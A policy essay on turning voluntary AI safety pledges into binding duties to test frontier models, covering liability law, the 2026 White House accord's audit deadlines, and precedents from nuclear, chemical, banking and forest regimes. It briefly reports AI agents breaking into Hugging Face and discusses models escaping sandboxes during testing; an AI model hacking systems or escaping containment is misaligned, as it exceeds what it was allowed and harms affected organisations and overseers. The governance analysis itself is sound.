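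American courts can also hold someone liable for carelessly carrying out a task they volunteered for, if others relied on them to do it. A hospital that skipped its own security checks because a developer had promised outside testing might have such a claim. But it would have to prove that it knew about the pledge and relied on it, which would be hard for most hospitals because few have read the Seoul commitments.

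In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state accused the company of ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT while knowing it was harmful to users. The suit also alleges fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Combining these claims makes sense because a judge who finds a company's assurances too vague to be false could still find its conduct careless.

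Negligence law has two weaknesses as a way to get models tested. Courts usually step in only after someone has been hurt, so the law compensates people harmed because a company skipped a test but rarely forces the company to run it. Like SB 53, negligence law may also encourage companies to promise less, since their safety policies could become evidence against them.

### Contracts and procurement terms

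In American or English law, a pledge is a contract only if it is definite enough to enforce, the parties meant to be bound, and, generally, each side gives something in return. A summit pledge usually meets none of these conditions. American courts sometimes enforce a clear promise given for nothing in return if somebody reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result, but the problem with the hospital arises there too.

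Governments can avoid these problems by writing the promise into an agreement while the company wants something from them. California attorney general Rob Bonta did this in 2025, when OpenAI needed his clearance to restructure. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that he signed a binding agreement requiring security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Yet the heading of his suit a year later cites consumer-protection and nuisance law, not breach of that agreement, possibly because the Unfair Competition Law provides for civil penalties, whereas contract law mostly compensates the injured party.

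Public procurement works in a similar way. A health ministry that buys an AI system can require the supplier to have an independent laboratory test each version before installation and hand over the report. If the supplier skips the test, a court only has to decide whether it breached the clause and whether the breach was serious enough to justify withholding payment or cancelling the contract. In the United States, a contractor that lies about its compliance in order to get paid can owe the federal government triple damages.

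If the contract refers to the supplier's frontier safety framework, the ministry's lawyers should attach a dated copy, because the supplier can rewrite the framework later. Even a well-drafted clause protects only the buyer, so the supplier could still sell the untested model to everyone else.

### Deadlines, audits and the White House accord

A voluntary promise is also harder to evade if it has a deadline and somebody outside the company checks it. No court enforces the deadline, so the practical test is whether an outsider can tell, on a given day, if the company has done what it promised. The legal effect comes later, when the company announces that it has met the deadline or passed the audit, because an attorney general can challenge that factual statement under consumer-protection law.

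The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) shows how a voluntary pledge can gain detail. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page text on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord set no dates for these layers. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way of enforcing it.

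On 3 December, the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. The table follows the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| September commitment | Date added in December | What each company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum is |
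| Internal team to check the controls | In place by 31 December 2026 | How much the team examines |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire, what to show them and when the audit ends |
| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether to meet on time, since it has only promised to aim for it |

The dates make it clear when a company has broken its promise. In October, a company with no auditor could say that it was still looking. If it still has none on 1 January, it will have broken its promise, and any journalist can find out by asking for the auditor's name. But Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could comply by signing a contract on 31 December for a report due in 2029.

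One change in wording could matter later. The September text asks companies to make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The December statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from a Reuters report, says "unexpected ways" instead. If a developer knew that a model might break out of its sandbox and ran the test anyway, the break-in would be unintended but not really unexpected. California makes almost that accusation against OpenAI when it calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The change may just be loose drafting, but the accord mentions that governments may eventually want to codify its measures, and legislators would then have to choose between the two words.

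The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step", but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. There is a good case for that view, since the companies went from signing the accord to agreeing on dates in about nine weeks, while Congress was at an impasse. The accord also covers Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and it includes outside audits, which legislators in California and New York had removed from their bills.

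Trump also argued to reporters that the models were "very complex" and hard for outsiders to get into. That is a decent reason to let a company's engineers design its controls, but a much weaker one for letting the company choose its own examiner and decide what the examiner may see. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

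Auditors have made some of the most specific criticisms. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. It could also agree to examine only a small part of the system and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent reviews of their work. Another auditor's commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), says in its full title that the accord "needs rules for people like me". It adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut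 by careless ones.

Both critics sell audits, and Schellman sells AI audits in particular. Strict qualification rules would probably bring established firms more work and keep out cheaper rivals, which is a reason to be sceptical of the exact rules the critics propose. But the gap they describe is real. Without a definition, one company could hire a laboratory that spends months attacking its models, another a consultant who spends a week reading its policy documents, and both would have an external auditor by 31 December.

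### When a government's promise binds it

Governments can sometimes bind themselves in international law by making a public promise. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the court held that the promise bound France, although France had signed nothing and neither country had accepted the promise. Its reason was that France had spoken publicly and, in the court's view, had intended to be bound. The court added that judges should interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action.

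AI summit declarations would rarely pass this test. France promised to stop one specific activity after one specific season, whereas governments at AI summits have mostly recognized that certain issues are important and agreed to explore others. Many texts also state that the signatories don't intend to be bound, as the joint statement by Britain and Norway does. In 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, a chamber of the same court refused to treat a remark by Mali's president as binding, partly because the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement if they had wanted one. That reasoning further weakens the case for treating summit declarations as binding, because governments at a summit could also make a formal agreement, with the other parties and often their lawyers present, but choose to issue a declaration.

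A head of government would come much closer to the French case by announcing that "from 1 January, no developer will release a frontier model in this country until our institute has tested it." If another state could find a court with jurisdiction, it could argue that the country owed the world a testing regime. Developers would still have no duty to submit their models until the government imposed one under domestic law.

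## When did non-binding agreements in other fields become binding?

In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, published voluntary guidelines on reporting reactor accidents. Twenty months later, governments adopted a treaty on the same subject. They agreed a voluntary text on forests in 1992 but still have no global forest treaty. Voluntary rules on hazardous chemicals and bank capital did become binding, by different routes.

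### Nuclear accidents

Before 1986, few binding international rules covered the safety of nuclear plants. A reactor stays in one country, unlike a ship or an aircraft, so governments mostly treated its safety as that country's business, according to *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006). After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to convene negotiators for a treaty. The prevailing view was that a treaty would take time and that advisory guidelines should come first, because treaty drafters might use them later.

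The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) had no legal force. It suggested that neighbouring states "may wish to consider" making arrangements with one another. But in it, experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, worked out in detail which accidents to report, what to tell neighbouring states and how to reach them at any hour.

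On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next day, but other governments learned of the accident only after a Swedish plant detected fallout on 28 April. From 21 July to 15 August, experts from 62 countries met in Vienna and drafted two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer who contributed to the volume by OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, notes that they based the notification convention on the 1985 guidelines and an IAEA working draft. The wording supports this:

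| Subject | Guidelines, 1985 | Convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Which releases count | Those that "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same phrase, plus "for another State" |
| When to report | Neighbours "should be notified forthwith" | The state "shall" notify affected states "forthwith" |
| Weather data | Conditions "necessary for forecasting the dispersion and dilution of the release" | Conditions "necessary for forecasting the transboundary release" |
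| Contact points | States "should identify and make known to each other" their authorities | Each party "shall make known" its authorities |

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October 1986. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

The duty became binding, but it has a large gap because the state where the accident happens decides whether the release could matter to other countries. Pelzer says the convention creates "obligations for the willing only". He points out that the Soviet Union claimed in 1986 that the release would do no harm abroad, so it probably wouldn't have reported Chernobyl even if the convention had been in force, and not reporting it would have been lawful.

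Italy, Austria and Switzerland saw the problem at the time and proposed that a state should also have to report an accident once it took emergency measures to protect its own people. That rule would have covered Chernobyl by 27 April, when the evacuation began. The negotiators didn't adopt it, and the minutes in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) record that Italy would not join the consensus on the convention's scope. The American delegate said that until the day before, he had been instructed to oppose any mention of nuclear weapons activities. As a compromise, the delegates agreed that states "may" report accidents outside the main list, which left weapons accidents to each government's discretion.

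The assistance convention lost more of its content before it was adopted. In the IAEA's working draft, a state that received a request for help had to use its "best endeavours" to provide it. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said of this duty that "it does not go very far". Under the final text, a state that receives a request only has to decide promptly whether it can help and tell the state that asked.

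Neither of the 1986 conventions required anyone to make a reactor safer. Governments adopted a convention on nuclear safety only in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Pelzer calls it an "incentive convention", one that sets safety goals and encourages states to work towards them without precise duties or compulsory dispute settlement. A duty to test AI models before release is closer to a duty to make reactors safer than to a duty to report accidents, so the speed with which governments agreed on the 1986 conventions is a poor guide to how quickly they could agree on a testing treaty.

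### Hazardous chemicals

In the 1980s, a company could often export a pesticide that its own government had banned, and the importing country might know little about it. Developing countries had long complained about this. The FAO, the UN's food agency, adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, and UNEP, the UN's environment programme, followed with guidelines on chemicals in 1987. Hough, who has studied the later treaty, links the FAO code to the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands. The connection is loose, because Bhopal was a factory accident that a rule on imports wouldn't have prevented.

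In 1989, the two organisations added a procedure called prior informed consent. When a government banned or severely restricted a chemical, participating importing countries learned of it through a UN register and were asked to say whether they would accept future shipments. UNEP's *London Guidelines for the Exchange of Information on Chemicals in International Trade* (1989) gave them 90 days to send a first reply and included a form for it. If a country didn't reply, exporters generally weren't supposed to ship the chemical there unless that country had already registered or allowed it. All exporting countries were "expected to participate" by respecting the replies.

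The European Community soon made the international consent procedure law for its own exporters. Applying it was one stated purpose of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2455/92* (1992). Competitors elsewhere might not have had the same legal duty, which presumably gave European exporters a reason to favour a treaty.

At the Rio Earth Summit that same year, governments called for a binding version by 2000. According to the Rotterdam Convention's official history, negotiations ran from March 1996 to March 1998, finishing two years ahead of that deadline. Governments adopted the treaty in Rotterdam that September, and it became binding when it entered into force in February 2004. In the meantime, they followed the new procedure voluntarily, and over 170 countries named authorities to handle it.

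The treaty's preamble, reproduced by the European Commission (2001), shows the voluntary text's influence by naming both the voluntary procedure and the London Guidelines. Exporting countries had been "expected" to respect importers' decisions, but under Article 11 each "shall" take legal or administrative measures to make its exporters comply.

Some provisions again became weaker. Importing countries now have nine months to reply instead of 90 days. Under the guidelines, one country's ban could be enough to bring a chemical into the procedure. The treaty generally requires notifications from two regions, and then every party present has to accept the listing. A few governments have used the need for unanimity to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list for years.

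The treaty's effect on people's safety is harder to establish. Krueger (2000), in *Information in International Environmental Governance*, judged the procedure partly by how often countries sent notifications and replies, because it is meant to improve decisions and doesn't directly reduce poisonings. He found that the binding version had made the exchange of information clearer and more transparent. Boston University's *The Effectiveness of Global Chemicals Treaties* summarises a later assessment by Henrik Selin. In one study, trade fell for more than 70% of the highly hazardous chemicals between 2004 and 2019, but Selin cautions that other causes, such as private farming standards, may have contributed, and that governments' trade data are often incomplete or wrong.

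### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before depositors do. In July 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted for risk, by the end of 1992. The committee has no power to make laws, and its members never turned the accord into a treaty.

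The United States and Britain pushed hardest for the Basel accord on bank capital. After Latin American governments ran into trouble with their debts in 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, and the banks complained that this would help their Japanese rivals, which held less. In January 1987, the American and British authorities proposed a common standard of their own. Foreign banks then had reason to worry about their access to New York and London. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians sought the accord largely to shift part of the cost of stricter rules onto foreign banks. Other scholars put more weight on the fear of another banking crisis, and the two motives are hard to separate because the accord served both.

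National and European law made the standard binding. Under the accord, the ratio "should be set at 8%", whereas under a European directive of December 1989, banks "shall be required permanently to maintain" at least 8% from January 1993. The directive also went further than the accord by covering banks with no foreign business. American regulators issued their own version in January 1989, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted something similar.

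A supervisor could calculate the ratio from a bank's accounts, but it didn't measure risk very well. A bank with $100 million in ordinary company loans needed $8 million of capital. The same amount in home mortgages required $4 million, and bonds issued by most rich-country governments required none. The requirement for company loans was the same whether the companies were thriving or nearly bankrupt, so a bank could take more risk without holding more capital. Japan had also won the right for its banks to count part of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, and this capital shrank when the Tokyo stock market crashed in 1990.

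The committee has since revised its standards twice without needing a treaty, but it still can't compel a government to follow them. In 2014, its reviewers judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" with the third version, but European banks only had to obey European law.

### Forests

The forest case had more powerful backers at the start than the chemicals case. In 1990, the G7 leaders called for a global forest agreement by 1992. Malaysia and India led the opposition among developing countries, which saw a treaty as a way for rich countries that had cleared much of their own forest to control poorer countries' resources. At Rio, governments settled for the Forest Principles, whose full title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement". Under one principle, states have a "sovereign and inalienable right" to use and develop their forests in line with their own needs.

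Negotiations continued through a series of UN panels, and some governments changed sides. By the late 1990s, Malaysia supported a treaty along with Canada and the EU, while the United States had joined Brazil in opposing one. Many environmental groups also opposed it, fearing that a weak treaty would legitimise existing logging. In 2007, the UN General Assembly adopted another voluntary forest text. European countries then tried to negotiate a treaty for their own region and gave up in 2013.

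The term "sustainable management" was part of the difficulty. Satellites can measure tree cover, but a government that replaces old forest with a plantation may report no loss of forest. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov has also argued that governments lacked reliable shared knowledge of how deforestation in one country harms others. After Chernobyl, by contrast, they had readings from their own monitoring stations.

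Timber did become subject to binding rules, though not through the Principles. The United States banned trade in illegally harvested wood in 2008, and the EU did the same in 2010. Those laws mostly depend on whether the logger broke the law of the country where the tree grew, so their drafters didn't need a global definition of good forestry.

### What the cases have in common

| | Nuclear accidents | Hazardous chemicals | Bank capital | Forests |
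|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pushed | The Netherlands, Sweden and the US from 1979; most governments after Chernobyl | Importing developing countries, with UNEP and the FAO | The US and Britain | The G7 at first; later Canada, the EU and Malaysia |
| Shock or market pressure | Fallout across Europe | Exports of pesticides banned at home; Bhopal more distantly | Debt crisis, Japanese competition, access to New York and London | Alarm over tropical deforestation, but no single shock and little market pressure |
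| Could outsiders measure compliance? | Partly: they can detect fallout, but the accident state judges its importance | Mostly: replies are on file, but trade data are patchy | Yes, though the ratio is a crude measure of risk | Tree cover yes, good management no |
| Early text | Precise content, no obligation | Precise procedure with deadlines | Precise ratio and date | Vague, with strong language on sovereignty |
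| Result | Treaty adopted after 20 months | Treaty adopted after 9 years, in force after 15 | National and European law from 1989; no treaty | No global treaty after 34 years |

In the three fields where rules became binding, drafters had earlier work they could reuse, and outsiders could at least partly check whether a government or bank had complied. The duties were also fairly narrow. A government could keep running its reactors under the notification convention, and an exporting country could keep making a pesticide that another country refused. The bank rules cost more to follow, but a large foreign bank that stayed outside them could have lost its business in New York.

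Non-binding agreements did not always become binding soon after a sudden disaster. The Basel accord followed a slow debt crisis, and the chemicals treaty came fourteen years after Bhopal. The IAEA issued recommendations on guarding nuclear material in 1972, and governments adopted a convention on the subject in 1979. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces that convention to a 1975 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and mentions no accident or theft that prompted it.

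### How far to trust the comparison

People remember the 1985 guidelines because a treaty followed them. By 2006, the IAEA had issued more than 200 publications in its old series on nuclear safety alone, and few people outside the field could name one. Including the Forest Principles only partly corrects for this bias, since they are famous for having failed. A fair test would count how many of all the voluntary texts from a given period, including forgotten ones, became binding. The next section comes closer to that with statistical evidence on wording.

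Four cases are also too few to separate the causes. The forest text was vaguer, harder to measure and more strongly opposed than the other three, so any of these differences could explain the result. The opposition may also have caused the vagueness, since negotiators might have written a more precise text if most governments had wanted a forest treaty.

Comparing the two nuclear accidents helps a little, because they involved the same subject and the same agency. Three Mile Island led to guidelines, and Chernobyl led to a treaty. But Chernobyl was far worse and spread fallout across borders, and the guidelines already existed by then, so we can't tell how much difference having a text ready made. It very probably saved time, but the public pressure of 1986 might have produced a later or worse treaty without it.

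A pattern that holds in one field may not hold in another. Environmental negotiators usually set commitments first and leave enforcement for later. In *Enforcing International Law*, David Victor (2000) argued that the evidence for this approach was misleading and didn't apply to global warming. High compliance with a treaty that requires little doesn't show how to enforce a costly duty.

### Which conditions hold for frontier models

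The small number of developers is the most favourable condition. Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have only one to three firms, whereas each type of nuclear-related equipment under export controls has six to 59 manufacturers. He proposes making access to chips depend on accepting oversight, much as access to New York and London helped to spread the Basel standard. Belfield acknowledges that this would work less well if developers found ways to build dangerous models with far less computing power. Restricting access to chips also wouldn't recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

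Developers and governments still share no measure of a model's danger, but an official can easily check whether a developer ran an agreed test, let in an outside evaluator and sent the report by a certain date. Under the chemicals procedure, a country likewise had to reply on time but could decide for itself whether to accept the chemical. A treaty on testing could start with the same kind of duty. It would also face the Basel problem, because developers might train a model to do well on the agreed tests without making it much safer.

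Outsiders can also detect some failures afterwards. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could find traces in its own systems, as Sweden found fallout from Chernobyl. Outsiders are much less likely to notice a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. The break-in helped produce the Call for Control and other voluntary texts, but nearly five months later there was no treaty, whereas governments had adopted two within five months of Chernobyl. The break-in did far less harm, and no international agency had already written guidelines on AI accidents that drafters could use.

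Rivalry between the United States and China is the hardest obstacle. The Cold War didn't prevent the 1986 conventions, but the superpowers gained little from hiding each other's reactor accidents. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, describes a sense of common interest among all governments with nuclear plants. The negotiators also kept weapons out of the compulsory part of the conventions. That would be much harder with AI, because the same model can write a company's software and help an army find targets.

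Testing can also slow down the leading country. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American developers had to test for a month before each release, they could lose a seventh of that lead. If both countries did the same tests, the lead might not change, but each government would need to believe the other was really testing. Basel's backers had a comparable worry about Japanese banks, but they could check those banks' published accounts.

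AI also changes faster than most treaties do. The chemicals convention took almost eight years to go from its first negotiating session to entry into force, and a test for AI models is likely to stop being useful much sooner than that. Finke adds that governments will probably change their minds about AI's risks and benefits more quickly than they do in other fields, so they will want a plausible way out of any agreement.

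Negotiators have dealt with changing science before by putting the duty in the treaty and the technical details elsewhere. The 1972 London convention on dumping waste at sea prohibits dumping high-level radioactive waste, but it left the IAEA to define "high-level". According to Watanabe, the agency issued a provisional definition in 1974 and revised it in 1978 and 1985. An AI treaty could similarly require testing before release and let a technical body update the tests. The existing network of AI safety institutes has some of the expertise, but its members would have to give it authority that they have so far kept for themselves. China, which hosts several of the leading developers, is also not a member.

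## Does deliberate ambiguity help or block a binding duty to test?

A treaty could require testing and leave only the choice of tests to a technical body. AI declarations usually leave much more open, including who has to test and by when. Defenders of such wording argue that it gets governments to start cooperating, and that firmer duties can follow. Critics reply that many governments will sign the vague text and stop there. Both claims have decent evidence behind them, partly because the two sides often mean different kinds of vagueness.

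### The case that ambiguity helps

Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, argue that states usually move toward a demanding treaty in stages, through non-binding declarations, vague undertakings or narrow agreements among a few countries. A government may not know how serious a problem is, whether it can rely on the other countries, or how people at home will react. A limited promise lets it find out before it promises more.

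*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises three routes that Abbott and Snidal describe. Governments can begin with a framework treaty and add detail, begin with a small group and add members, or begin with a non-binding text and make it binding. The theory therefore supports starting with a small group and a precise text as much as starting with a vague one. Abbott and Snidal also thought that states often prefer soft law for its own sake, so a government that signs a declaration may not plan to go further.

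The simplest argument for loose wording is that more countries will accept it. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, stayed out of the Seoul declaration six months later and signed again in Paris in 2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of Britain's approach to AI regulation. The lack of a new testing pledge in Paris may have made it easier for China to sign, but the United States and Britain still didn't.

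Vague texts can also create the experts that a precise law would need. No government had an AI safety institute before the Bletchley summit, so if a treaty had required official tests in 2023, there would have been hardly any official testers to run them. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025), which covers AI policy in the Gulf states, describes soft-law texts as "proto-statutes" that prepare companies for later duties and train the lawyers, auditors and engineers who will enforce them. The study also gives some support to the view that ambiguity blocks a binding duty. It finds that many ethics codes demand "algorithmic transparency" without any audit procedure, which leaves compliance staff with a goal but no specific steps to take.

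A loose text also gives governments time to learn, provided they treat it as temporary. Wang and colleagues point out that companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly describes soft law as a transitional tool that can build momentum towards treaties. One of its models is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. Wassenaar is a mixed precedent. It dates from 1996 and still isn't a treaty, but many members write its control lists into national law, which they can do because the lists are very precise.

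### Why general words age better than vague ones

Loose wording may also help an old rule cover a new technology. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) argues that general words do this well and vague words do it badly. A general word names a broad category, while a vague word has unclear edges. If a park had banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885, drivers of the first cars could have ignored the ban. A ban on "vehicles" would have kept them out. A ban on "unsuitable vehicles" would have led to arguments over whether each car was unsuitable. Canfil calls the flexibility of general words "convergent", because readers tend to agree on what they cover, and the flexibility of vague words "divergent".

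To test the theory, Canfil held a writing contest, with about $25,000 in prizes, for 450 advanced law students and practising lawyers from five American law schools. Each participant read an invented treaty, set in 2039, that limited every country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. They then wrote an opinion on whether a new satellite counted towards the limit. Canfil randomly varied three things:

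- The satellite was either a small advance on earlier ones or had an orbit of a new kind.
- The treaty defined restricted satellites either in specific terms or in looser ones.
- The client was either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite and badly wanted to launch it.

Under the specific treaty, participants readily restricted the ordinary satellite but tended to allow the novel one. The estimated effect was large (4.8 points on a seven-point scale). Under the looser treaty, they tended to restrict both. Working for the inventing government made no significant difference to their conclusions, but it changed their reasons. Advisers to the neutral office relied on the plain meaning of the text, while advisers to the government more often warned that a convenient reading would damage the government's credibility.

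The looser treaty contained two general provisions and two vague ones. The experiment suggests that general wording can outweigh vague wording in the same text. It didn't include a treaty that was only vague, which would be the closest match for many AI pledges. The participants were competing for prizes, and a company's lawyers might read a rule differently with a product worth billions at stake.

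Canfil adds two cases from chemical weapons law. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, at under 350 words, condemns the use in war of poisonous "or other gases" and anything analogous. Many governments thought this ban covered the powerful new tear gases that American forces used in Vietnam. Because so many did, the United States eventually gave up most uses of tear gas in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, lists chemicals by structure. The Russian nerve agent novichok wasn't on the list when attackers used it in Britain in 2018, and governments needed more than two years to add it.

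The contrast is less sharp than Canfil makes it, because the 1993 convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. That arguably helps his theory, because the general ban already covered novichok and only the detailed lists needed updating.

The same distinction applies to AI. A duty to test "every new model" is general, so it would cover kinds of model that nobody has built yet. Requiring tests "as appropriate" is vague and largely lets the developer decide what the duty covers. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is specific, but it would miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power. The EU partly avoids this problem because its own threshold only creates a presumption.

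A clause can be both general and vague. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the Council of Europe treaty as technology-neutral, which should help it cover future systems. But its parties need only require testing "where appropriate", so a government could agree that the treaty covers a new system and still decide not to require testing.

Canfil expects states that are confident of a lasting technological lead to prefer rules that new inventions can make obsolete. If so, a leading AI power might accept a precise list of today's tests more readily than a general duty to test whatever comes next.

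### The case that ambiguity blocks

The most common complaint is that signatories can claim to comply without doing anything, as several could under the Paris Declaration of 2026. This may also weaken the pressure for a law, because a minister can tell parliament that the companies have already promised. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. But politicians can also use these promises to argue for a law, as Senator Wiener did when he presented SB 53 as codifying what companies had already promised.

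A vague phrase can also cause problems when each country decides for itself what it means. Suppose ten governments promise "rigorous" testing. One accepts a company's own report, another sends in a government laboratory, and a third requires an outside auditor. By the time they meet to negotiate a treaty, each has officials who know its system and companies that have paid to comply with it. They may find it harder to agree than they would have at the start.

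Vague text also gives legislators less detail to write into law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes incorporation by reference, in which a law makes a technical standard binding by citing it. This works well when the standard specifies tests and records. If a law cited a promise of "appropriate" testing, someone would still have to write the standard.

Some governments may want the ambiguity to last. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that states unsure which technologies and rules will prevail may put off commitments so that they keep access to several suppliers. To keep that access, such a government would sign a vague text but refuse a firm one.

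Shaffer and Pollack go further and argue that soft law can work against hard law. Powerful states tend to use the two together when they broadly agree, but when they disagree about who should bear the costs, they may promote new texts to undermine the ones they dislike. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. AI looks rather similar, since the EU has binding rules for frontier models and the American government sees no need for global controls. A government that disliked the EU's testing rules could sponsor a looser text and call it the international norm, though there is no good evidence that anyone drafted an AI declaration for that purpose.

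Schwab and colleagues found that half of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had no binding AI instrument of their own. In those jurisdictions, the strongest text was often guidance, a code of practice or an unpassed bill. This could mean that the move from declarations to binding rules has stalled, but it would also fit the early years of a slow process that eventually succeeds.

### What governments did with "shall" and "may"

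Negotiators don't choose their words at random, so it is hard to test whether vague wording causes inaction. They tend to use flexible terms for the duties that governments least want. If governments then neglect those duties, they might have done the same under precise wording.

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found that the wording of the 1991 Paris Principles was largely accidental. These non-binding principles, which are unrelated to the AI texts named after the city, describe how a country should design a national human rights institution, an independent body that may, for example, investigate abuses or advise on new laws.

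Fifty people from 35 countries met for three days to discuss these institutions. Few of them represented governments, and few expected a formal text. Four participants, from institutions in Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote one in private and produced it on the last day. The meeting adopted it without debate, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993, without a vote. Governments therefore had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked.

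The drafters also knew little about some of the alternatives. "We didn't have Google," someone close to the talks recalled. Hardly any Latin American ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints against the state, attended the meeting. The final text covered features typical of their offices in weak wording or not at all.

Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had. The Principles use firm wording, usually "shall", for eight safeguards, such as the power to advise on legislation. They use flexible wording, usually "may", for nine, such as the power to hear individual complaints. They do not mention the other five, which include protection against dismissal without cause.

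They then checked whether the firm terms were just the easy ones. Institutions founded before the meeting had, on average, 63% of the features that later got firm wording and 64% of those that got flexible wording. The two groups of features had been about equally controversial in Paris. Experts also rated them about equally hard to implement, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale, though only two decades later. None of these checks is conclusive, but together they make it much more plausible that any later difference came from the wording.

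Among countries that founded their institutions after the meeting, the estimated chance of adopting a safeguard was 55% if the Principles left it out and 74% if they recommended it firmly. Recommending a safeguard in flexible wording did no better than leaving it out. Authoritarian states responded most strongly, adopting 42% of the omitted safeguards and 81% of the firmly recommended ones, compared with 60% and 73% for democracies.

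Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the meeting:

| Countries | Safeguards with firm wording | Safeguards with flexible wording |
|---|---|---|
| All | Rose from 65% to 78% | Fell from 65% to 58% |
| Democracies | Rose from 65% to 76% | Barely changed, from 65% to 64% |
| Authoritarian states | Rose from 65% to 81% | Fell from 64% to 44% |

Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted international approval without a powerful watchdog, so they met the firm terms and cut back elsewhere. A network of human rights institutions encouraged this by giving an "A" grade to members that had all the firmly recommended features.

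This comparison is more tentative because it is between different countries, only 30 of them authoritarian. Safeguards that the Principles left out also became rarer in authoritarian states, although that decline was not statistically significant. The data therefore give good reason to think that flexible wording failed to protect a safeguard, but not that it did more harm than leaving the safeguard out.

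In Chile, a bill proposed an institution that couldn't hear individual complaints. A minister defended the bill by arguing that this power was not indispensable under the Principles. A UN representative objected that every other such institution in Latin America had it. Yet Chile included several firmly recommended features that were rare in the region, such as seats for civil society.

Firm wording may also have delayed some countries. Linos and Pegram looked at a dozen countries that had no active institution, though one might have been expected. In most of them, civil war, dictatorship or isolation would probably have prevented one whatever the text said. But they found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have acted sooner if the firm terms had been looser.

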